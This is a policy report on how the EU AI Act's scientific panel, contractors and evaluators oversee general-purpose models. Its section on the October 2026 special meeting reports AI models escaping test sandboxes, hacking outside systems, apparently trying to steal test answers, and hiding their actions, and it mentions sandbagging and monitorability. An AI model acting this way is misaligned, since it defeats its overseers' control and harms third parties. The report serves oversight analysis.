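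Paying for alerts would create its own problems. Members could earn money by writing warnings, and a provider would point out that its accusers had been paid. One compromise would be to pay only for alerts that win a majority, since the writers would have to convince 31 members, most of whom had nothing to gain. The AI Office could also formally request work on a risk as soon as members raise it, but members would then need the office's approval to be paid for a warning the office might not want.

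### Is a majority of 60 too slow?

The panel could vote on an alert by email in a day, because the regulation sets no minimum period for voting. The regulation also allows the panel to adopt more detailed procedures for alerts, which could include an emergency vote.

Turnout is a bigger problem than speed. An alert needs a majority of all members, not just of those who vote, so members who don't vote because they are travelling, busy or unsure effectively vote no. An alert needs support from just over half of voters if 60 members vote, but from 78 percent if only 40 do. In the example, 33 of the 44 voters, or three-quarters, supported the alert. With the same level of support among 40 voters, it would have received 30 votes and failed by one.

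A member who stays out of the vote because of a conflict of interest also makes the alert harder to pass, because the regulation doesn't lower the number of votes needed.

The panel would be safer collecting 31 explicit votes than relying on the silence procedure. An alert needs "a decision by at least a simple majority of the members", and a provider could argue that members who never replied didn't decide anything.

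The European Commission justified the majority requirement by citing the possible consequences of an alert for a provider. This concern is reasonable because the provider has no right to comment before the panel sends an alert, and news of one could frighten customers and investors even if the AI Office closed the alert a week later. A lower threshold would also let a small group of like-minded members speak for the whole panel.

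On the other hand, an alert doesn't force the provider to do anything. The AI Office reviews it first, and the provider gets a chance to defend itself before any fine. A threshold of 20, the same as for an information request, would still require broad support but be much easier to reach in August or over Christmas. The case for 31 would be stronger if alerts were public by default, because they would then be more certain to damage a provider's reputation.

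In an emergency, the chair could phone the AI Office. The Commission doesn't need a formal alert to use its powers, so an informal warning can work just as well if the office is willing to listen. A formal alert matters most when the office doesn't take informal warnings seriously.

### Does anyone outside have to know?

The secretariat probably doesn't have to publish alerts. It must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations" on its tasks under Article 68. Since alerting is one of those tasks, one could argue that an alert is a kind of opinion and that the secretariat must publish at least an edited version. But the regulation deals with alerts in a separate chapter, which doesn't mention publication, and the AI Office could reply that an alert is a step in enforcement.

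The rules for closing an alert are the weakest part of the design. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses an information request and must report regularly to the AI Board on such requests. Neither duty applies when it closes an alert. Member states will learn that the panel was refused documents it asked for, but may never hear that 31 experts warned of a danger and the office took no action. The experts can't freely tell anyone either, because they have signed a declaration of confidentiality.

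Alerts sometimes need to be kept secret. Publishing one might reveal a way around a model's safeguards that still works, or warn a provider about an investigation before the Commission has secured the evidence. Some alerts will also be wrong, and a provider shouldn't suffer for a suspicion that the office checked and rejected.

The AI Office could still give the panel its reasons in confidence and tell the AI Board about every alert it closes. It could also publish the number of alerts each year and what happened to them, without naming any models. The regulation allows all three, so the office could start without a change in the law.

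Journalists and researchers can request a copy of an alert under the EU's general rules on access to documents. The Commission can refuse in order to protect an investigation or a company's commercial interests, and it would often have grounds to do so.

### The special meeting of October 2026

*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on qualified alerts from August 2025, during the year before it gained its full powers. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*, the article did not apply until 2 August 2026. The discrepancy had no practical effect, because the panel had no members for most of the year in between.

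The first real test came from two incidents that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that the models were trying to steal the hidden answers to their own test. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

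A different group of scientists, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, was the first to publish an assessment. On 21 September, its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the OpenAI incident. The UN General Assembly established this 40-member panel. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, also sits on the EU's panel.

Bengio said the incident had combined three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed this. The UN panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better containment would help with the security lapses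 but might not solve the training problem. In its brief, the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

The EU panel held its special meeting on 9 October, with Virkkunen attending. It had three subjects, according to the European Commission:

- incidents in which people lost control of a model
- monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why
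- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems.

An alert has to concern a particular model, so only the first of these subjects was an obvious basis for one. The other two are industry-wide trends, although evidence that a particular model had become very hard to monitor could also support an alert.

On the day of the meeting, Virkkunen said the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). But no one had yet tested the rules on such a case.

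### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

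After the special meeting, panel members contributed questions to these requests. The European Commission asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk noted. The special meeting had discussed monitorability, so the panel may have influenced this part of the inquiry.

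On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information, and the Commission could still change its plans.

The companies' best defence may be that the incidents happened during tests. The AI Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still in development. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around this by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

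That argument should be much stronger for a model already on sale than for one no customer has ever used. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, which The Next Web described as a flagship. If customers could already use it, the Commission can argue that OpenAI had a duty to assess its risks, and that an escape during a test is evidence about those risks wherever it happened.

An alert about an unreleased model could also fail because the law doesn't yet treat it as a general-purpose model. The panel would do better to write about a released model that behaves similarly, and use the incident as supporting evidence. It would also have to explain why the risk exists "at Union level". In the autumn, the Commission was still asking whether the breaches had affected the EU, although The Future Society and other groups had already stated in an open letter that AI systems attacked European IT systems.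 A risk at Union level doesn't require past damage in Europe, but a European victim would make the alert more convincing.

### Why has there been no alert?

The Commission's accounts of the special meeting and of the panel's regular meeting on 23 November mention no alert. The panel may still have sent one, since the AI Office probably doesn't have to publish alerts.

The simplest explanation is that the panel had little to gain from an alert. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the incidents themselves, and the AI Office was already asking questions. An alert would have given the office two weeks to decide on a measure, but the office had already chosen one. Contributing questions was quicker and didn't require 31 votes.

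The Commission can use much stronger powers without an alert. Article 91 doesn't require one for a request for information, and Article 92 mentions alerts only as one possible reason for an evaluation. The Commission also doesn't need one to restrict a model or impose a fine. The open letter urged the EU to use all of these powers if the companies' answers prove inadequate.

These incidents were an easy case for the panel, because everyone already knew about them. A risk that only a few members have noticed, in a model whose provider denies there is a problem, would be a much better test of whether alerts work.

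## Are the experts independent of AI companies and of the Commission?

There is no public evidence that a panel member or contractor has favoured an AI company or the Commission. This is weak reassurance, because the panel has published no opinions, and the contractors have published no results, in which bias could show. The rules are strict about experts' current jobs with AI companies but much looser about past and future ones. They do little about experts' dependence on the Commission.

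### What do the rules require?

| | Panel member | Appointed expert | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current ties to a provider | No job or contract that could affect independence | Must stay independent throughout the appointment | No work that risks affecting impartiality |
| Past ties | Must declare the past five years, but no automatic bar | Commission weighs at least the past 12 months | Commission assesses them, with no fixed period |
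| Declaration | Yes, and the Commission must publish it | Yes, but no explicit duty to publish | Yes, but no explicit duty to publish |
| Joining a provider afterwards | No ban | No ban | No general ban |

Panel members may not work for a provider, or have a contract with one, during their term. The European Commission's 2025 regulation on the panel limits this ban to ties that "could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". Some limit is necessary because organisations that release much simpler AI systems are also providers under the AI Act. A university with its own chatbot might be one, and without the limit its professors could not join the panel. But people could still disagree about whether the ban covers smaller ties, such as one paid lecture at an AI company.

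The Commission's October 2024 draft required members to have no conflict of interest at all. The final version requires only independence from providers, as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) noted, so work for a think tank or for copyright holders doesn't automatically count against a candidate.

Members still have to declare such work. The form attached to the European Commission's call for applications covers jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, seats on advisory bodies, research support and expert testimony from the past five years. Members must also declare current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the panel's field, and relevant interests of their partners, parents and children. Research support counts even if it went to the member's institution, so a professor may have to declare a company's grant to a colleague.

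Commission staff decide case by case whether a declared interest is a conflict. The Commission publishes the declarations but asks search engines not to list them, so readers have to know where to look.

The European Commission's 2026 regulation on evaluations lists factors for judging the independence of appointed experts, including ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider, and contracts with any provider over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Because the Commission only has to take these factors into account, a company that worked for OpenAI six months ago could in principle evaluate an OpenAI model. The Commission must also consider whether the expert has evaluated models for it before, but the regulation doesn't specify whether that counts for or against the expert.

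The EU's Financial Regulation sets the rules for contractors. A bidder has "professional conflicting interests" if its past or current work affects, or risks affecting, its capacity to perform the contract independently, impartially and objectively. The Commission must verify that a bidder has no such interests before awarding it a contract, and relies mainly on a signed declaration. The check also covers subcontractors, and the bidder must replace any that fail it.

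The European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration* describes this as a change in the law to exclude bidders with professional conflicts. The exclusion isn't quite automatic. Under an annex to the regulation, the Commission "may" reject a bidder whose conflicting interests could harm its performance, so officials must judge how serious a conflict is.

The European Commission's summary of the AI safety tender contains no independence clause. The full tender specifications may have one, as those for the Commission's chatbot tender did.

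### How do the medicines and food agencies compare?

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) also rely on outside scientists and have had longer to develop their rules. In the Future of Life Institute's comments on the draft evaluation rules, Uuk cited a three-year period at the EMA and a five-year period at EFSA. The two periods serve different purposes.

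The EMA bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. The restriction also covers consultancy and strategic advice, even if the expert was unpaid and had no formal contract. EFSA requires experts to declare their interests from the previous five years, but this requirement doesn't by itself exclude anyone.

The AI panel matches EFSA on disclosure, since its form also covers the previous five years. It is much weaker than the EMA on exclusion, because a scientist could apply to the panel days after leaving an AI company.

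Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and joined the panel in June 2026. A three-year rule would have kept him out until October 2027, well into the panel's two-year term. But former employees aren't always loyal to the company. Jacob Hilton, another panel member who used to work at OpenAI, signed a 2024 open letter asking AI companies to protect employees who raise safety concerns.

### What did the Future of Life Institute propose?

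Uuk argued that the draft rules for appointed experts were narrower and weaker than those at comparable agencies. The Commission adopted some of the institute's proposals but not the toughest ones.

| Proposal | Final regulation |
|---|---|
| Ban current ties to providers, including research funding, computing access and advisory posts | Partly: experts must stay independent, but the regulation doesn't name these ties |
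| Require declarations of interest that cover close family | Yes |
| Publish the declarations | No |
| Remove experts who lose their independence | Partly: the Commission may do so but doesn't have to |
| Ignore past ties until 2 August 2028 | No |
| After that date, exclude anyone with a conflict in the previous 12 months | No |
| Ban experts from joining a provider for 12 months after the appointment | No |

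The institute proposed treating past ties in two stages. Until August 2028, someone could have gone straight from an AI company to evaluating models for the Commission. After that, a conflict involving any provider in the previous 12 months would have excluded the expert automatically. The Commission would also have weighed ties from the two years before those 12 months, but only ties to the company whose model was under evaluation, and it would not have had to exclude the expert. The final regulation applies one rule from the start, which is stricter than the institute's proposal for the period until August 2028 and looser than its proposal for the period after.

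Uuk wanted the Commission to be required to remove a compromised expert, including one who had hidden a serious conflict of interest. The expert would also have had to report any new conflict immediately and stop work until the Commission decided what to do. The final rule on termination allows the Commission to end an appointment but includes none of these duties. The final text also doesn't mention hidden conflicts, although the Commission could probably treat one as proof that the expert never met the criteria.

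The lack of a 12-month ban is the most serious gap. An expert who hopes to work for a provider has a reason to be lenient long before having a job offer to declare. A ban wouldn't remove that hope, but it would prevent a quick reward.

The regulation is stricter about the provider's advisers than about the Commission's own experts. If a company's outside lawyers or technical experts see the Commission's confidential file, they must tell the Commission if they later take a job with that company or one of its competitors. This duty lasts until three years after the investigation ends. The Commission's experts must keep what they learned secret, but they have no such notification duty after their appointment, even though they may have examined the model's weights. Extending the duty to them would be a mild reform and wouldn't stop anyone from taking a job.

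### Would stricter rules leave enough experts?

The main argument against strict rules is that few people know how to test advanced models, and many of those who do learned at the companies that build them. Uuk accepted much of this argument, which is why the institute proposed the lenient first stage. A former employee may also know where a company's tests are weak.

*The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), took a much harder line. ICCL argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly, so the Commission could not manage conflicts of interest and should avoid them altogether. It expected no shortage of good candidates, since the EU and its member states already fund leading academics. It suggested that, if there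 were too few, scientists with conflicts could join the Advisory Forum instead.

ICCL and Uuk could both be right, because ICCL was writing about the panel and Uuk about people who evaluate models. More than 1,000 people applied for the panel's 60 seats, and a professor of law or biosecurity can do useful work there without having worked for an AI company. Evaluators need practical skills that are much rarer outside the industry.

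The breadth of a ban also affects how many experts the Commission can choose from. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30 people in Europe could lead an evaluation, and 12 of them left AI companies within the past three years, three from each of four companies. If the Commission excluded all 12 from every evaluation, it would have 18 people to choose from. If it excluded them only from evaluating their former employer's models, it would have 27 for each of the four companies. The narrower rule would remove the most obvious conflicts while excluding far fewer people from each evaluation.

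The Commission could also lose a case because of weak rules. ICCL cited a March 2024 judgment, *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA*, as an example of a successful challenge over impartiality. EU courts consider whether there is a legitimate doubt about an expert's impartiality, so a provider wouldn't necessarily have to prove bias.

Ties to a company's critics can cause the same problem. The Future Society, which the panel's vice-chair Nicolas Moës has led, was one of the groups behind the open letter about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. This doesn't show that Moës would judge either company unfairly, but a provider facing an alert would probably mention the connection. The declaration form covers public positions for this reason.

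### How many panel members work for contractors?

At least one panel member has ties to organisations that work on the AI Office's contracts, and probably four do. The European Commission's list of members gives their nationalities but not their employers.

- Adam Gleave is a co-founder of FAR.AI, which leads the contract on CBRN risks and has a subcontract on harmful manipulation.
- Markus Anderljung has been a research director at GovAI, a subcontractor on CBRN risks.
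- Hjalmar Wijk has been a researcher at METR, which has a contract related to loss of control.
- Michael Chen is probably the METR policy researcher of that name.

If all four still hold these posts, they make up 7 percent of the panel. The number could be higher, because the winners of two lots are unknown. Ties through universities are harder to count. For example, academics from Oxford are helping with the sociotechnical contract, but that is a very weak tie for a panel member in another Oxford department.

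None of the four could have used a panel seat to win these contracts. The Commission awarded the loss-of-control work in late 2025, and *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* appeared in February 2026, four months before the Commission announced the panel's members.

The rules allow these overlaps, since the ban on jobs and contracts applies only to providers. Such people are also useful on the panel because they know what the tests can and can't show. But a member might have to judge their own organisation's work. For example, if the AI Office asked the panel whether the CBRN thresholds were sensible, Gleave would have an interest in the answer.

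The next tender could create another problem, because panel members may learn which tests the AI Office wants to buy before other bidders do. Under the Financial Regulation, the Commission can reject a bidder that helped prepare the tender documents if its involvement distorts competition and there is no other remedy. A simpler solution would be to give every bidder the same information and keep members who work for likely bidders out of discussions about future purchases.

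### How would recusal work?

In the case of the CBRN thresholds, the secretariat could proceed as follows.

1. It checks the members' declarations and finds Gleave's post at FAR.AI and Anderljung's at GovAI.
2. The Commission, after consulting the chair, appoints a rapporteur and two contributors with no stake in the contract.
3. The secretariat decides whether Gleave and Anderljung may attend the meetings, comment on the draft or take part in the discussion.
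4. If the panel votes, the two abstain.

The guidance accompanying the declaration form allows each of these restrictions, so the secretariat can choose whichever suits the conflict. It could let Gleave explain how FAR.AI built a test and answer questions, then ask Gleave to leave before the others discuss it. Excluding both completely would be safer, but the reviewers would lose the people who know the work best.

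Conflicts can also arise when the Commission appoints a panel member to evaluate a model. If the member is already helping the panel decide whether to classify that model as a systemic risk, the Commission must assess whether the appointment could affect the member's impartiality in the classification work. If it could, the Commission must give that work to someone else.

Outsiders can't tell how strictly the secretariat applies these requirements. The missing rules of procedure should cover independence, but the regulation doesn't require the secretariat to record recusals publicly. Each opinion could end with a list of the members who took no part, which would fix this with almost no extra work.

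Some experts have indirect ties, through an employer or a colleague. Mantas Mazeika, for example, works at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026), whose director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised the AI company xAI. It would be sensible to consider this tie before giving Mazeika a task about xAI's models, though it isn't evidence of bias and doesn't make Mazeika an xAI contractor.

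University funding raises a similar issue. If an AI company supported the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge, the three current panel members who belong to it would all have to declare that support. It is less clear whether they would have to declare a grant to another Cambridge department, because the form refers to a member's "research entity" without defining the term.

### Do evaluators depend on the companies they test?

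Evaluators that take no money from AI companies can still depend on them. METR has said that it accepts no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, but it has used free model access and computing credits from those companies. A company unhappy with METR's findings could give it less time with the next model.

Some evidence suggests that this dependence hasn't silenced METR. In its report on OpenAI's o3, METR warned about sandbagging and also stated, as Uuk noted, that it had only limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. An evaluator trying to please OpenAI would have had good reason to leave both points out. But one frank report can't show whether METR has ever softened another.

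Contractors can also depend on AI companies for fees. Epoch AI, another of the AI Office's contractors, built a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath with money from OpenAI. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know about OpenAI's role. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open about this. The episode is a reason for the Commission to ask contractors who else pays them and who can see the tests they build, though it doesn't show that Epoch AI tilted the benchmark in OpenAI's favour.

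Uuk warned that a focus on contracts could miss research funding, computing credits and seats on advisory boards. The final regulation doesn't mention these, but it lists shared "resources" among the factors, and the Commission could read that word to cover credits. It would be better to ask every appointed expert how much free access and computing they receive, and from whom.

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access to an appointed expert, so the expert doesn't need the provider's goodwill for that evaluation. But an organisation like METR also needs the companies' cooperation for its own research, and it may worry about losing that cooperation when it writes a critical report for the Commission.

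### Are the experts independent of the Commission?

The panel has much less protection from the Commission than from AI companies. The Commission appoints and pays the members, assigns their tasks and runs their secretariat. The AI Office must also set up the system for managing conflicts of interest, according to ai-act-law.eu, which reproduces Article 68. The Office therefore has a large say in whether the people who advise it, and may criticise it, are independent enough.

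Some of this is normal for an advisory body, and someone has to organise the work. But the Commission could use these powers to avoid unwelcome advice. It could give a sensitive task to members who are likely to agree with it, or use a minor conflict of interest to keep a critic out of a vote. The call for applications provides no appeal against such a restriction. Nothing public suggests that the Commission has done either.

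Under the regulation, the Commission may also dismiss a member who breaches the rules on independence or confidentiality. The call adds a vaguer ground, that the member is "no longer capable of contributing effectively" to the group's deliberations. That is reasonable if someone stops attending meetings, but it could also describe a member who keeps disagreeing with everyone. The regulation doesn't include this ground, so a member dismissed for it could argue that the Commission had exceeded its powers.

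Panel members serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew, so those who want to stay have a reason not to annoy it. A single term of four or five years would remove this incentive, but the panel would be slower to bring in new expertise in a field that changes quickly.

The members do have some protection. Article 68 forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone, including the Commission. They can start work on their own initiative, and the secretariat must publish most of their opinions. Most also have university posts, so losing a panel seat would cost them little money.

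University posts don't make the experts fully independent of the Commission, however, because the Commission provides some public research funding. ICCL treated such funding as a reason to trust academics, since they don't need a company's money, but a professor who hopes for another EU grant may hesitate to embarrass the Commission. This pressure is probably weak, because the AI Office doesn't decide most EU research grants.

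Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's new lead scientific adviser, was still on the November list of panel members, though the list may be out of date. If he holds both posts, he is advising the office from the inside while sitting on the body that is supposed to advise it independently. Giving up the panel seat would resolve this.

Contractors depend on the Commission more directly, because it is their client. METR gets only a small part of its income from its contract, so losing it would hardly threaten the organisation, but a smaller contractor might find it harder to give the AI Office unwelcome news. Some contractors also have past work to defend. Technopolis Group helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice and is now developing tools for checking compliance, so it may be slow to notice a fault in the Code.

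Contractors and external evaluators also have different financial incentives. A contractor that finds a serious risk gives the AI Office a reason to buy more work on it, whereas an external evaluator that finds one may lose a client. Neither incentive proves that a result is wrong, but if the two test the same model and reach different conclusions, the AI Office should check the methods and raw results before it trusts either conclusion.

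## Do the contracts and the panel build research capacity?

The contracts probably build some lasting research capacity, but most of it will stay with the contractors, and none of it is public yet. The scientific panel adds much less, because its members were already experts when they joined and give it only part of their time.

Research capacity means the people, methods, tools, infrastructure and published knowledge that remain usable after a contract or term of office ends. Compliance support only helps the regulator check whether a provider follows the rules. The same work can turn out to be either. For example, 50 simulated hospital networks built by a contractor would be compliance support if the AI Office used them for only one case, but research capacity if evaluators were still adapting them in 2030.

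Five tests help to tell the two apart:

- **People:** does the work train new specialists, or keep existing ones in the field?
- **Methods:** can someone else repeat the work or adapt it?
- **Tools and infrastructure:** will any software or computing access outlast the contract?
- **Published knowledge:** can outside researchers read and criticise the results?
- **Skill inside the AI Office:** can the office's own staff do more than before?

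### Do they train people?

The tender covers risk models, tests, procedures and briefings, but not training for new evaluators, so any training will be a by-product of the contracted work. That could still be valuable, because a group with three years of funding can hire a junior researcher, teach them to build tests and keep them long enough to use what they learned. This benefit is an inference from the length of the contracts, since it is unclear how many people the contractors have hired with the money.

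The benefit also depends on what the contractors would have done otherwise. METR, which relies mainly on donations, would probably employ mostly the same people without its contract. For a smaller organisation, such as SaferAI or Algorithm Audit, the contract could pay for posts that would not otherwise exist.

The Commission can use the contractors' skills during their contracts but will have no claim on their time afterwards. Most of the contractors working on CBRN risks or loss of control are American.

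The panel adds little research capacity because its members' time is limited. If each of the 60 members worked ten days a year, the panel would supply 600 working days, or slightly less than three full-time employees. The AI Office and the national authorities would have to share those days, leaving little time to train anyone.

### Will the methods and tools last?

Some parts of a risk model go out of date faster than others. In the invented ransomware case, criminals will probably still follow the same three steps in 2030. The estimates of how often they succeed at each step need revising more often, as defences and models improve. The tests go out of date fastest, because once a model can take over every simulated network, evaluators can't use those tests to measure how much better the next model is.

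A new contractor could update the estimates in 2029 if the current contractors hand over their reasoning along with the final numbers. Otherwise it would have to start again. The public notice doesn't make clear how much of the reasoning the office will receive or who will own it.

The reference procedures and reporting templates are more promising, because future evaluators could use them with tests that don't exist yet.

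The agentic evaluation interface has the best chance of outlasting its contract, provided that the office can maintain it and keep paying for the computing power.

The panel has published no tools or methods.

### Who chooses the questions?

The Commission set the contractors' tasks to suit its enforcement powers, which is a good reason to see the contracts as compliance support. If a contractor noticed, for example, that people who rely on a model for a year become worse at spotting its mistakes, it would probably need other funding to investigate, because a long study of users fits none of the tasks well.

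A regulator's questions can also lead to research that few others have a reason to do. AI companies have a commercial interest in setting their danger thresholds high, and academics get little credit for designing a reporting template. If the contractors work out how to turn a risk scenario into a defensible threshold, other governments could use the method.

The contracts and the panel could build research capacity only if the Commission published their results. It currently does not, so neither adds to published knowledge.

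### The JRC's published studies

The Commission has commissioned some research that is publicly available. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre (JRC) worked closely with the AI Office to run a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies on how to decide which models the AI Act covers and which pose systemic risk. The JRC announced all six in October 2025.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) addresses how to tell whether a model has "high impact capabilities", a problem that the compute threshold can't solve. It suggests combining the results of several existing benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds a few underlying factors behind many related scores. Earlier research cited in the paper found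 that three factors explained about 97 percent of the variation in models' results.

The analysis gives each benchmark a weight. In simplified form, a model's overall score is

S = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

where each b is a benchmark result and each w is its weight. The regulator compares S with the score of a reference model. Suppose there are three benchmarks with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the reference model scores 60, 50 and 80. Its overall score is 63. A new model that scores 70, 45 and 85 gets 67, so it is above the threshold despite doing worse on the second benchmark. To save money, a model that does badly on individual benchmarks can skip the rest.

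Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as their reference model but left the final choice to the Commission. They recommended updating the benchmarks, threshold and testing procedure every six months. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and a model that only matched it would be far behind the leading models in late 2026. A published method therefore creates lasting capacity only if someone keeps it current.

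Openness still has clear advantages. The studies' default licence lets anyone reuse them if they give credit. Hobbhahn and colleagues list the weaknesses of their own method, including doubts about what the underlying factors mean. They also suggest adding private benchmarks, so the method can be public even if some questions are secret.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, by another group (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), examines how to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The group's work reached a wider scientific audience through a related paper, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

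Some of the experts have since taken on other roles connected to the office. Marius Hobbhahn and José Hernández-Orallo, who worked on the categorisation study, now sit on the scientific panel. Jaime Sevilla, who worked on the compute study, leads Epoch AI, one of the contractors. All three were already established researchers, but the AI Office now has advisers who know the legal problem as well as the science.

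### Did the studies change the rules?

The experts contributed to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which explain when a company counts as the provider of a general-purpose model. It is harder to trace a particular rule to a particular study, because the Commission also consulted the public.

The guidelines resemble the experts' proposals in two places. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to decide whether a modified model is a new one. A regulator could test both versions and compare their behaviour, or use a proxy that takes less work, such as the computing power spent on the change. The guidelines use computing power. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

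Pacchiardi and colleagues left the exact threshold to policymakers and recommended experiments to test how well such proxies predict changes in behaviour. Those experiments would be useful because a company can remove a model's safeguards with far less than a third of the original compute.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) also resembles the guidelines on timing. It proposed that providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to a training run, and the guidelines expect providers to estimate their compute before the main run begins.

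The Commission defined a general-purpose model by a simpler rule than the experts proposed. The experts' framework, presented at NeurIPS, would test a model in four broad areas of thinking and combine the results into a measure of generality. Under the Commission's guidelines, the main criteria are whether training took more than 10^23 operations and whether the model can generate language, images or video. Providers can check this without running any tests, but it is a much cruder measure of what a model can do.

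Other proposals have had little visible effect so far. Erben and colleagues called for regular reviews of compute thresholds. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported that an internal Commission note made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Dozens of models were about to cross the existing threshold.

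The same internal note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. This probably delayed any use of the study on a model's "reach". CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* explains that the study proposes the number of users as an indicator of that risk. The remaining study, edited by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), recommends running the most expensive safety tests only on models that exceed a capability threshold or will have high-risk uses.

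When the studies came out, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* that they could shape enforcement. They still could, since the Commission has only just begun to enforce the rules. If it classifies a model that falls below the compute threshold, it could start with the benchmark method.

### The Network of Evaluators

The AI Office started bringing testers together before it bought any tests. Its *Call for evaluators* invited organisations to submit summaries of their published research for an online workshop, which the Office held in December 2024. The topics ranged from CBRN risks to discrimination and disinformation. Someone at the testing organisation PRISM Eval shared the call on LessWrong and pointed out that applicants had to be based in Europe or have a European leader.

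More than 70 organisations took part in the workshop, which led to the Network of Evaluators, a group of research institutions, companies and government bodies. The network aims to improve the science of evaluation and align it with the Act and the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *O Serviço IA da UE organiza um seminário presencial*, a Portuguese version of the invitation to a second workshop.

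The second workshop took place in Brussels on 28 April 2025. Organisations submitted evaluations in advance, and independent reviewers judged them against criteria for proportionate testing. Participants then discussed the criteria. This is a direct way to improve methods, because evaluators learn where other specialists think their tests are weak.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that the Commission told EU lawmakers the reviews would inform its rules for evaluations. The article also notes AI companies' concerns about confidentiality. The final rules require that the Commission's access to a model suit the purpose of the evaluation. This requirement fits the theme of the workshop, but nothing public shows that the idea came from the workshop.

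Bertuzzi reported that the Commission planned no further workshops, but it later held one on external evaluators in July 2026, and another is due in January 2027. The network still looks more like a contact list than an institution. The Commission defines its members as those who agreed to join at one of the first two workshops. In 2026, membership merely shortened the application for the July workshop. The network has no known budget for research or training, so members have to find their own funding between meetings.

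### How much testing is proportionate?

The April workshop led to a paper in *Science* in February 2026, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026). EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate, so a provider could challenge a test that costs far more than it needs to. The paper turns this principle into three questions about a test.

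First, the test has to be suitable, meaning it provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous. It should also be sensitive enough to detect changes in performance, which it no longer is once every new model passes it.

Second, the test has to be necessary, meaning that no other test would be at least as informative and less of a burden. The burden includes money, time, computing power and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model.

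Third, the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit.

In an invented example, a quick test costs €10,000 and scores 40 points for information, a medium one costs €50,000 and scores 70, and a slow one costs €80,000 and scores 65. The slow test isn't necessary, because the medium one is cheaper and more informative. The regulator then has to decide whether the medium test's extra 30 points over the quick test are worth another €40,000.

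Mougan and colleagues applied the same reasoning to three published tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw, so a model that fails is unlikely to manage a real attack, but one that succeeds may have needed the hint. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most varied set of flaws and gives the most reliable statistics, but appears to cost the most. A regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if it saw signs of higher risk.

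Measuring information is the difficult part. There is no agreed scale like the points in the invented example, and Mougan and colleagues present this as a problem for future research. They ask test developers to document how informative and burdensome each test is, so that others can compare them. The AI Office could ask its contractors to do this for the tests they are building.

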